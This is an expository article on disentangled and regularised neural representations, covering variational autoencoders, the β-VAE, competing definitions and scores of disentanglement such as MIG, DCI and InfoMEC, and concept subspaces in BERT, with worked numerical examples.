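# Disentangled and regularised representations: training a neural network so that each unit stands for one concept

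## Latent dimensions, penalties and the claim to be tested

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Training adjusts the network's weights to produce good outputs, but ordinarily does not constrain what each intermediate number stands for. Someone who inspects a trained network therefore finds thousands of unlabelled values. Designers of disentangled and regularised representations try to avoid this by adding a constraint during training, hoping that the network will use one number for size, say, and another for colour, instead of several numbers that each depend on both.

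An *encoder* is a network, or the front part of one, that takes an input and returns a vector, usually much shorter than the input. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 values, which an encoder might reduce to ten. Each of the ten numbers is the image's value on one *latent dimension*. A *decoder* turns the ten numbers back into an image, and an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input form an *autoencoder*. A *unit* is any single element that someone hopes to interpret, whether a latent dimension, a neuron, or one of the filters with which an image network scans for a local pattern. A *factor of variation* is a property that differs between observations and helps to generate them, such as the angle of the light in a photograph. A *concept* is a property that people have a name for, so a factor of variation may not be a concept.

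### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

Suppose one encoder describes rectangles by their width w and height h. Another returns (w + h)/√2 and (h − w)/√2, which are the same two numbers after rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The next layer begins by multiplying its inputs by weights, and those weights can be changed to undo the rotation exactly. The two networks then give the same output for every rectangle, even though only the first has a coordinate for width. A loss that depends only on outputs therefore has the same value for both.

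The argument holds for large networks too. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained here to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. For each unit they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared those regions with pixel-by-pixel labels for more than a thousand visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap (the shared area divided by the area that either region covers) exceeded 0.04. They then applied a random rotation to the layer. The rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent.

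Accuracy is therefore not evidence of readability. The result also counts against the idea that the original axes were arbitrary, because if they were, a random rotation should have made little difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had given that idea some support by reporting that random directions in a network's activation space pick out images with as clear a common theme as single units do. But this evidence came from looking at rows of images, including handwritten digits, which is a weaker test than counting matches to a fixed list of concepts, because a viewer can find a theme in a great many rows.

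The axes probably matter because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes the axes different from all other directions. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with activation functions that single out other directions. In small image autoencoders, the activations then clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the usual axes. It is an open question how far this carries over to large networks, where many other design choices may favour other directions.

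Ordinary training thus gives units some tendency to line up with something, but doesn't guarantee what. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example of a neuron that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

### What a penalty changes

If many internal arrangements produce equally good outputs, the designer is free to prefer some of them. The usual way is to add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

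total cost = loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Its effect can be seen in a model with two weights that predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the training data consist of one example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, y = 2. The squared error is then (w₁ + 2w₂ − 2)². It is zero for every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), so the data don't determine which pair to choose.

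We now add a penalty with λ = 0.08. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the weights that minimise error plus penalty are (0, 0.99), and the model uses only x₂. If it is the sum of their squares, they are about (0.39, 0.79), and the model uses both inputs. The penalty determines which model we get but barely worsens the fit, since the squared error stays below 0.001 in both cases. A large enough λ worsens the fit much more. At λ = 8, the absolute-value penalty pushes both weights to zero and the model ignores its input.

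Suppose the data were in fact generated from x₁ alone, with weights (2, 0). Neither penalty would reveal this, because each selects the weights that make it smallest, regardless of how the data were generated.

Rudin and colleagues express all of interpretable machine learning in this form, as a loss plus a constant λ times an "interpretability penalty", with optional hard constraints. The penalty may favour sparsity, agreement with physical laws, or disentanglement, depending on the field. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) interprets λ as the increase in loss a designer would accept to lower the penalty by one unit. If the loss is the share of misclassified training cases and the penalty is the number of leaves in a decision tree, λ = 0.01 means the designer would give up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one leaf.

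### The variational autoencoder

Much of the work on disentanglement starts from the model that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They assume that each observation x is generated by first drawing a latent vector z from a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*, and then drawing x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. In the standard version, the prior is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder is a network that computes p(x|z).

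The encoder runs the other way, but it returns a distribution q(z|x) instead of a point. For each latent dimension it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training the decoder receives a *sampled code*,

z = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise for each coordinate. Because the noise enters from outside, the result is a smooth function of μ and σ, and gradient descent can adjust the encoder through it. The vector of means alone, without noise, is the *mean code*. People who want one fixed description of an image can use the mean code, although it is the sampled code that passed through the decoder in training.

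Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. That requires a sum over every possible z, which is out of reach. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive a substitute by splitting the quantity in two:

log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here E is the average over codes that the encoder samples for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Dropping the last term therefore leaves something that cannot exceed log p(x). This is the *evidence lower bound*. Since p(x, z) = p(x|z)p(z), it can also take the form

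bound = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The average measures how well the image is reconstructed, and is high when the decoder, given the sampled code, assigns high probability to the original image. The divergence penalises codes that stray from the prior. Minimising the negative of the bound is the same as minimising a loss plus λ times a penalty, with λ = 1.

For Gaussians, the penalty is the sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) over the latent dimensions. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but it is useless to the decoder because it carries only noise. A dimension that encodes a value precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8. Training will keep such a dimension only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than that. The β-VAE, the best-known variant of the model, increases the penalty by multiplying the divergence by a constant β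 greater than 1.

### Building readability in, or explaining afterwards

Penalties of this sort belong to *intrinsic* interpretability, in which the designer makes the model's own parts readable. In *post-hoc* explanation, an analyst instead studies a finished model with an outside tool, such as a simpler model that imitates its predictions. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies a method as intrinsic if the model uses the readable parts in its computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output.

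Rudin argues for intrinsically interpretable models where the stakes are high. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but a score that used only age and criminal history could have produced a similar pattern, because both correlate with race in the data.

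She also denies that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. She conjectures that many models usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and that at least one of them is probably readable. The line of equally good weights in the two-weight example is a small case of this. Her evidence is strongest for tables whose variables are already meaningful. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and were about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

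Oh (2024) replies in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that such explanations are approximate, but that this is no reason to reject them. Scientists already accept readable models, which only approximate the world, so they can also accept explanations that approximate a model. Oh judges an explanation by whether it leads to something testable. In a study of pancreas tissue, explanation methods drew attention to the distance between hormone-producing islets and fat cells. The researchers then measured that distance and found it smaller in patients with type 2 diabetes. This is a good defence of post-hoc methods in science, where a measurement can catch a misleading explanation. It does not cover a judge or doctor who has to act on an explanation without testing it, and Oh limits the argument to scientific uses.

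Practical considerations also favour explaining networks after training. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), most firms lack the expertise to build a readable model, and the simple models they could use, such as decision trees, are not competitive with ready-made networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) predicts that post-hoc analysis will remain important in the medium term, because deployed systems still have conventional architectures that were not designed to be readable.

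Calling a model "intrinsically" interpretable also does little to establish that it is. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* notes that the constraint often covers only part of a model, and the rest is ordinary, unreadable layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted".

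### Images with known factors

Verification is easiest on data whose factors the experimenter controls. The standard example is dSprites, a collection of simple images that a program draws from five settings: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. An experimenter can vary the scale, hold the other four fixed, and record which latent dimensions change. The settings vary independently, so knowing one does not help predict another.

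Disentanglement is harder to test on photographs. Beds and lamps tend to appear together, and Rudin and colleagues point out that people label the objects in a picture but not the lighting or the style of the furniture. A model could therefore separate out a real factor without improving its score. In materials science, where the relevant patterns often have no definition yet, there may be no labels to compare with. The same survey, from 2021, found convincing separation of objects and parts on simple synthetic datasets such as dSprites, but not on realistic collections such as ImageNet. A good score on dSprites is therefore evidence of how a method performs in a favourable case.

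### The claim in five steps

Take the statement "latent dimension 3 stands for scale", made about a network trained under a penalty. It combines five claims:

1. The penalty achieves its statistical goal. If the goal was independent latent dimensions, they are independent after training, and this holds for the code that people go on to read, whether sampled or mean.
2. That goal picks out the factors of the data. The independent dimensions correspond to scale, rotation and so on, and not to some mixture of them that meets the goal equally well.
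3. The unit carries only its own factor. Dimension 3 moves when the scale changes and stays put when the shape does.
4. People recognise it. Viewers who see a series of images in which only dimension 3 varies will say, without a hint, that the size is changing.
5. The model's output depends on it. If the network goes on to make a prediction, altering dimension 3 alters the prediction as a change of size should, and the network does not get the same information by another route.

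Some methods skip a step. A concept layer, for example, trains its units on labelled concepts, so it doesn't need independence to find the factors. One step can also hold while another fails. A dimension may perfectly track one geometric pattern in a material yet mean nothing to anyone who looks at it, and a dimension that everyone recognises may have no influence on the prediction. Testing step 1 requires only measurements on the codes, while steps 2 and 3 require the true settings behind each image. Step 4 requires human subjects, and step 5 requires changing the unit and observing the effect on the output.

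## What "disentangled" means and how it is scored

A network that satisfied steps 2 and 3 of the claim would have latent dimensions that match the real factors of the data, with each dimension encoding only its own factor. Most researchers who call a representation "disentangled" mean something like this, but they have not agreed on one definition, so a network can count as disentangled under one definition but not another.

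### Rival definitions

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently of one another, and that usually only a few change from one moment to the next. They argued that a good representation should separate as many of these factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. This differs from the older goal of invariance. A face recogniser that is invariant to lighting discards information about it, whereas a disentangled code represents lighting separately from the other factors. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) give the usual short definition, which is that a change in one factor should change one coordinate of the code.

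The short form does not settle what counts as a factor, or whether a factor may need more than one coordinate. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, answered both questions with group theory, the mathematics of reversible transformations. Their example is a grid on which a single object moves up, down, left and right, and changes colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. Horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes form three groups of transformations, and each changes one property while leaving the others alone. Let f be the map from a state w of this world to its code. The code is disentangled if two conditions hold:

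- Every transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on the code, so that g·f(w) = f(g·w). Moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart.
- The code space divides into three subspaces, and each changes only under its own group.

A subspace may have any number of dimensions, with axes at any angle. The definition also depends on the chosen division into groups. For example, a code with one subspace for position and one for colour is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but not if horizontal and vertical position count as two. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural division and leave finding it to later work.

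In 2018, Eastwood and Williams took a more practical approach and split the idea into three measurable properties, known together as DCI. *Disentanglement* is high when each unit captures at most one factor. *Completeness* is high when each factor is captured by a single unit. *Informativeness* is high when the factors can be predicted accurately from the whole code. Other researchers call the first two modularity and compactness. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) notes that "disentanglement" can now mean either the first property or all three together, so readers have to check which sense a paper is using.

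The narrow property matters most to someone who wants to interpret individual units, because no single label is right for a unit that stands for both scale and shape. Two units that both stand for scale are less of a problem, since both can be correctly labelled "scale".

### Independent, sparse and recognisable

Units can be independent without being disentangled, and disentangled without being independent. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the search for independent components "appears similar" to disentangling, and many later methods treat the two as the same. If the width and height of the rectangles in the earlier example varied as independent Gaussians with equal spread, the rotated coordinates would also be independent, although each mixes width with height. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fruit images, where colour depends on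 the type of fruit, so two units that tracked type and colour perfectly would be dependent.

Sparsity is also distinct from disentanglement, and Bengio and colleagues list it separately. In a sparse code, most values are zero for any given input. Every dSprites image has a value for all five of its settings, so a disentangled code for it need not contain any zeros. A neuron that responds only to dining tables and Greek-style buildings is inactive on most images but represents two concepts.

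Disentanglement also does not guarantee that people will recognise what each unit represents. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) therefore treats interpretability as a third requirement, alongside informativeness and separability.

### Scores based on holding a factor fixed

The earliest scores use the experimenter's control over the images. For the BetaVAE score, introduced with the β-VAE, the evaluator picks a factor at random, say scale, and draws pairs of images that share a scale but differ at random in everything else. The evaluator encodes both images in each pair, takes the absolute difference on every latent dimension, and averages over the pairs. A dimension that encodes only scale will have an average difference near zero. A linear classifier is trained to predict the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.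 Locatello and colleagues used 64 pairs for each average, with 10,000 averages to train the classifier and 5,000 to test it.

The FactorVAE score replaces the linear classifier with a simpler majority-vote rule. The evaluator draws batches of images that share the value of one factor and, for each batch, finds the dimension that varies least relative to its usual variance. The rule matches each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least, and the score is how often this match correctly identifies the fixed factor.

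Both scores have a serious weakness. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code in which every unit was an equal mixture of two factors, and its BetaVAE score was still a perfect 1.0. When a factor is fixed, the two units that contain it vary less. Each factor has its own pair of units, so the classifier can identify the fixed factor without error. The score therefore shows that the factors can be distinguished using the code, but not that each unit represents only one of them.

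### Scores based on a table of units and factors

Most other scores start from a table with a row for each unit and a column for each factor, then reduce it to one number. Each entry measures how strongly that unit and factor are related. Suppose there are K factors v₁ … v_K and L units z₁ … z_L. The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty about a factor v before any unit is known, and the *mutual information* I(v; z) is how much knowing a unit z reduces that uncertainty.

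The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, compares the two units that are most informative about each factor:

MIG = average over factors of [I(v; z_best) − I(v; z_second)] / H(v)

SAP, short for separated attribute predictability, has the same structure but replaces mutual information with S, the success of a simple predictor that receives one unit only:

SAP = average over factors of [S_best − S_second]

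Both formulas look along a column of the table, so they measure completeness. The *modularity score* looks along a row. If v* is the factor most closely related to unit z, the unit's score is

modularity = 1 − Σ I(v; z)² / [(K − 1) × I(v*; z)²],

where the sum covers every factor except v*.

For DCI, the evaluator trains a *probe*, a separate model that predicts each factor from the whole code, and reads off how important each unit was to the prediction. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, write R_ij for the importance of unit i in predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor sum to 1. Dividing a row by its total gives P_ij, the share of unit i's importance that belongs to factor j. Then

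disentanglement of unit i: D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

completeness for factor j: C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij

The overall disentanglement D is the average of the D_i weighted by each unit's total importance, so a unit with zero importance has no effect. The overall C is the unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's average error.

With three factors (shape, scale and rotation), a unit whose shares are (0.9, 0.1, 0) has a sum of 0.9 log₃ 0.9 + 0.1 log₃ 0.1 ≈ −0.30, so D_i ≈ 0.70. This score does not mean that 70 per cent of the unit belongs to one factor, since the share for shape is 90 per cent. A unit with shares (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a sum of about −0.63 and scores about 0.37, which is well above zero even though the unit is split evenly between two factors.

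Suppose a code has four units: units 1 and 2 both encode scale, unit 3 encodes shape and unit 4 encodes rotation. Every unit has one meaning, so D = 1. But the probe for scale gives units 1 and 2 equal importance, so completeness for scale is 1 − log₄ 2 = 0.5. The MIG for scale is 0 because the two best units tie. The opposite fault occurs when one unit encodes both shape and scale and no other unit encodes either. Completeness is perfect for both factors, and the MIG can be perfect too, but the unit's disentanglement is only 0.37. A high MIG is therefore poor evidence that a unit encodes only one factor.

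### Later replacements

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, object that a gap between the two largest entries ignores all the others. Their set of scores, InfoMEC, uses a ratio instead. They divide each mutual information by the entropy of the factor, which gives a value N between 0 and 1, and compute for each unit

r = largest N in the unit's row / sum of the row.

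The modularity part, InfoM, is the average of r over the units, rescaled from the range [1/K, 1] to [0, 1]. InfoC, the compactness part, applies the same formula to columns. A third score, for explicitness, measures how simply the code encodes each factor. If the shares in the worked example were values of N, a single unit would score as follows.

| Relation to the three factors | DCI disentanglement | Modularity score | InfoM |
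|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three scores rank the units in the same order but give them very different values. One unit has a nearly perfect modularity score of 0.99 but still has a visible trace of a second factor.

The scores also depend on how the evaluator fills in the table. Evaluators usually estimate mutual information by sorting each unit's values into bins, often 20, but Hsu and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the choice of bins. They instead estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points. DCI scores similarly depend on the choice of probe. Carbonneau and colleagues gave each factor two identical units. A random forest (a probe made of many decision trees) used both, and completeness was 0.7. A lasso probe, which penalises the absolute size of its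 weights, dropped the duplicate, giving a false completeness of 1.0. On pure noise, the lasso version still gave more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best general choice, although it was the slowest score they tested. People who select models by different scores often end up with different models.

Eastwood and colleagues connect DCI to the stronger idea of identifiable factors. If D, C and informativeness all equal 1 and there are as many units as factors, each unit is one factor, up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling. This holds provided that zero importance means the probe does not use the unit. High informativeness alone does not show that a code is disentangled, because a code that mixes all the factors evenly can let a linear probe recover them perfectly and still have D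 = 0. They also add two scores: size, which is K/L, and their own version of explicitness, which is high when a simple probe does as well as a complex one. On photographs of a robot arm, autoencoders with 10 and 500 units were almost equally informative (0.99 and 1.0), but explicitness rose from 0.72 to 0.93. Larger codes are easier for a probe to use, but this does not show whether a person could interpret them.

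If a code has more active units than factors and each unit carries exactly one factor, at least two units must carry the same factor, so the code is modular but not fully compact. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) accepts this and gives priority to modularity, which seems the right choice for reading units. In a test by Hsu and colleagues on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, their own model scored 0.99 on InfoM (modularity) but only 0.53 on InfoC (compactness), below the 0.62 of an older method.

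### A factor that goes round in a circle

An angle is a single factor, but one number represents it badly. The number jumps from nearly 2π to 0 when the angle completes a full turn, although the picture hardly changes. Two units that hold the cosine and sine of the angle avoid this jump. Carbonneau and colleagues scored such a code for four angles. DCI with a random forest gave 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness, while the MIG was 0.0. Someone who relied on the MIG would therefore reject what is arguably the best code available.

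The symmetry definition handles this case well. Its stricter, linear version requires each transformation to act on the code as a matrix. Under this version, Higgins and colleagues represent each circular property of the grid world by a point on a circle in its own two-dimensional subspace. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) develops a measure of how closely a trained model matches this structure. When Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the grid world, it gave position and colour separate axes but lost their circular structure, since a straight axis has two ends.

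Rotation in three dimensions is even harder to disentangle. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed, so the three rotations do not form independent groups. Under the symmetry definition, all three have to share a subspace, so a benchmark that listed them as three factors would require a separation that no code can achieve.

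### A concept that needs many dimensions

Profession is a natural concept with no natural order. Placing nurses, surgeons and poets along one axis would put some of them next to each other for no reason. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, argue that scores which assume one dimension per factor are unsuitable for concepts like this, and they score subspaces instead. They train simple linear classifiers on the part of the representation inside a concept's subspace, and on the part that remains after its removal. This gives four measures:

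- *Retention* is the accuracy with which the subspace predicts the concept.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy with which the remainder predicts it.
- *Purity* is the error rate when the subspace has to predict some other concept.
- *Interference* is the error rate when the remainder has to predict that other concept.

High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept. High purity and low interference mean that it is disentangled from the other one. (Leakage here is information outside the concept's place. *Concept leakage* in a concept layer is extra information inside it, which is closer to a lack of purity.)

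They used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector, on short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. They located each concept's subspace in two ways: from the weights of a classifier for that concept, and with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. All figures are percentages, and the "best" rows list the scores that the full vector or a constant guess would give.

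| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, classifier weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, best | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, classifier weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, best | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The classifier's direction predicts gender almost perfectly, but so does the rest of the vector after that direction is removed. BERT therefore doesn't store gender in a single place, which an analyst who measured only retention would have missed. The relation between gender and profession is also asymmetric. The gender direction contains as little information about profession as it could, partly because one dimension can hardly separate 28 classes, but the profession subspace found by LEACE predicts gender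 with about 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for guessing. One concept can therefore be disentangled from another without the reverse being true, so each concept needs its own score.

Enlarging a subspace can reduce its purity as well as its leakage. In a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 1,172 voices and tested it on new speakers. As they enlarged it from 40 to 500 dimensions, leakage fell from 39.7 to 6.9 per cent, but purity also fell, from 89.0 to 30.2 per cent, because the subspace captured more information about speech sounds.

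These measures suit natural concepts better than DCI does, but they test a weaker claim. Rotating all the axes of a layer moves its subspaces without altering what they contain, so all four scores would stay essentially the same, even under the rotation that removed 80 per cent of AlexNet's distinct concept detectors. Carbonneau and colleagues would count this as an advantage, since they think a score should not depend on the direction of the axes. That is reasonable if the aim is to erase or edit a concept, but it does not help someone who wants to know what unit 3 means.

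### Concepts that overlap

All the usual scores assume independent factors, and some of them give a perfect code a low score when the factors are correlated. Suppose a dataset of fruit images is half bananas and half strawberries, half the fruit are yellow and half are red, and 90 per cent of the images show a yellow banana or a red strawberry. One unit encodes exactly the type and another exactly the colour. Each unit still carries 0.53 bits about the other's factor because the factors are related, and InfoM comes to about 0.31. A DCI probe should largely avoid the problem, because it has access to both units and can predict colour from the colour unit alone.

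Overlap in meaning is a worse problem, because a better estimate can't remove it. Suppose the concepts are "sofa", "couch" and "lamp", and one unit responds to exactly the objects that people call sofas or couches. Its shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so its DCI disentanglement is 0.37, the same as for a unit that confuses shape with scale, even though the fault is in the list of concepts. This problem arises in practice with large vocabularies. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) describe images by their similarity to thousands of words and phrases, and found that synonyms make many concepts appear present at once. Their system, GRACE, learns a gate that scales down the less relevant ones.

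### Scoring without the true factors

Every unit score described so far requires knowing the true factors, either to hold one fixed or to fill in its column of the table. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

A high score shows only that units don't mix the labelled factors with one another. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and scored it with some of the factors unlabelled. DCI stayed at its maximum, as it should, while the modularity score fell. But DCI would also be at its maximum if a unit mixed scale with an unlabelled factor such as lighting, because the table has no column for lighting.

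A few statistics need no labels. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* measures how much information a unit carries about the image and how much it shares with the other units. These statistics test step 1 of the claim, but they cannot establish steps 2 or 3, because the rotated rectangle coordinates would pass.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers working with natural data have mostly changed the question. Naowarat and colleagues need labels only for the concepts they want to study, not for everything that generated the data. Peirone and colleagues use no concept labels. They take their vocabulary from words that are frequent in captions, rebuild each image's vector from a few of those concepts, and check whether the chosen concepts agree with human perception and whether the rebuilt vector still works on other tasks. They report improvements of 10.6 per cent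 on a benchmark of agreement with human perception and 7.5 per cent on a multiple-choice video task that tests the rebuilt vector. These results are useful evidence that the concepts are recognisable and that the description keeps what the tasks need, but they are not evidence about step 3, because a concept weight that also carried something else could look right to people and do well on both tests.

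## Statistical independence as a training penalty

Scoring a code requires the true factors, which the designer of a training method usually does not have. Independence is an attractive training goal because designers can measure it from the codes alone, by testing whether one latent dimension helps to predict another. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers published six methods that pursue this goal or a similar one. Five change the loss of the variational autoencoder, and the sixth, InfoGAN, uses a generative adversarial network.

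### Factorial codes

The idea is older than deep learning. A *factorial code* keeps all the information in the input, and its components are statistically independent. In 1989 Horace Barlow and two colleagues proposed finding binary factorial codes by minimising the sum of the bits' separate entropies. This sum is never smaller than the entropy of the whole code, which is fixed as long as the code loses no information, and the two are equal only when the bits are independent.

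Suppose four inputs occur with probabilities of 72, 18, 8 and 2 per cent, and have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. The entropies of the two bits are 0.47 and 0.72, which add up to 1.19 bits, exactly the entropy of the inputs. If the two rarest inputs swap codes, the second bit's entropy rises to 0.83 and the sum to 1.30. Both codes identify every input, but only the original one is factorial, meaning that its bits are statistically independent.

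In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation. Each unit of the code has a predictor that learns to predict its value from the other units, while the unit learns to make that prediction fail. The best possible outcome is a factorial code, in which the units are statistically independent. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) lists this among several early methods that did not scale well to complex data.

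### Measuring dependence

The excess of about 0.1 bits in the second binary code is its *total correlation*. For a latent vector z with d dimensions,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_d)).

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes obtained by picking an image x at random from the whole dataset and sampling a code from q(z|x). The product on the right is the distribution the codes would have if each dimension kept its individual distribution but varied independently of the others.

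For two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 gives −½ ln(1 − 0.64), or about 0.51 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Weak correlations contribute very little, about 0.02 nats at ρ = 0.2.

### The β-VAE

The β-VAE minimises

cost = −E[log p(x|z)] + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with β > 1.

Higgins and colleagues derived this from a constrained problem, in which the network must reconstruct images as well as it can while keeping the divergence from the prior below a fixed limit. They expected disentanglement for two reasons. The prior has independent dimensions, so codes that stay close to it should have nearly independent dimensions too. A tight limit also favours efficient codes, and they hypothesised that the most efficient code for images made from independent factors would separate those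 factors.

The main evidence for the β-VAE came from *traversals*, series of images that a decoder produces when one latent dimension changes and the others stay fixed. On pictures of chairs, an ordinary variational autoencoder mixed width with viewing angle and leg style, while a β-VAE with β = 5 separated all three. On photographs of celebrities, a β-VAE with β = 250 learned dimensions for skin colour and colour saturation. But another dimension combined age and gender, changing an elderly man into a younger woman.

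Higgins and colleagues also reported that the β-VAE outperformed every model they compared it with on the BetaVAE score. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) undermines that result by showing a β-VAE that ignored rotation but still scored 100 per cent on dSprites, in a test that left out shape. The model had one dimension each for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. When all three varied, the classifier could identify rotation as the fixed factor by elimination.

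The right β depends on the dataset and the architecture, and Higgins and colleagues found no way to calculate it in advance. They suggest choosing it with a score, which requires some labels, or by looking at traversals. Human judgement about the factors can therefore enter through the choice of β, even though training itself uses no labels.

### What the KL term contains

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the penalty into three parts. Averaged over the dataset, it is

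average KL = E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)],

where E is the average over images and over the codes sampled for them. Add and subtract log q(z), and do the same with the logarithm of the product of the q(z_j). The prior has independent dimensions, so log p(z) is the sum of the log p(z_j), and the terms regroup as

average KL = E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/∏ q(z_j)] + Σ E[log q(z_j)/p(z_j)].

Each of these is a familiar quantity:

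- E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] is the *index-code mutual information*, I(x; z). It measures how much a sampled code reveals about which image it came from.
- E[log q(z)/∏ q(z_j)] is the total correlation.
- Σ E[log q(z_j)/p(z_j)] is the *per-dimension KL*. It compares the overall distribution of each dimension with the prior and ignores the relations between dimensions.

Only the total correlation concerns dependence, but β multiplies all three.

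An encoder could store one property in two dimensions, with μ₁ = μ₂ for every image. If these means are Gaussian with variance 0.8 across the dataset and the noise on each dimension has variance 0.2, the sampled dimensions are two standard Gaussians with correlation 0.8. The average KL from the prior is 1.61 nats, of which 0.51 is total correlation and 1.10 is information about the image. The third term, the KL between each dimension's distribution across the dataset and the prior, is zero because both are standard Gaussians. Raising β, the weight on the average KL, from 1 to 4 adds 4.83 nats to the loss, of which 3.30 come from the information term.

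The encoder can avoid the penalty for dependence by storing the property only once. If one dimension has means with variance 8/9 and noise with variance 1/9, and the other carries only noise, the code conveys the same 1.10 nats and the average KL is also 1.10. Even the ordinary penalty, with β = 1, is lower for this code than for one that stores the property twice. Once the duplicate is gone, the encoder can lower the penalty further only by discarding information.

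This is why a large β blurs the reconstructions. The precise latent dimension in the earlier example, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty at β = 1 and 15.2 at β = 4. If that dimension encodes a detail that improves the reconstruction by 10 nats, encoding it lowers the total loss at β = 1 but raises it at β = 4. Without the detail, a decoder trained on a pixel-by-pixel loss does best by drawing the average of the possible images, so a sharp edge that could be in several positions comes out soft. Kim and Mnih add that if β is high enough, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors, so disentanglement suffers as well.

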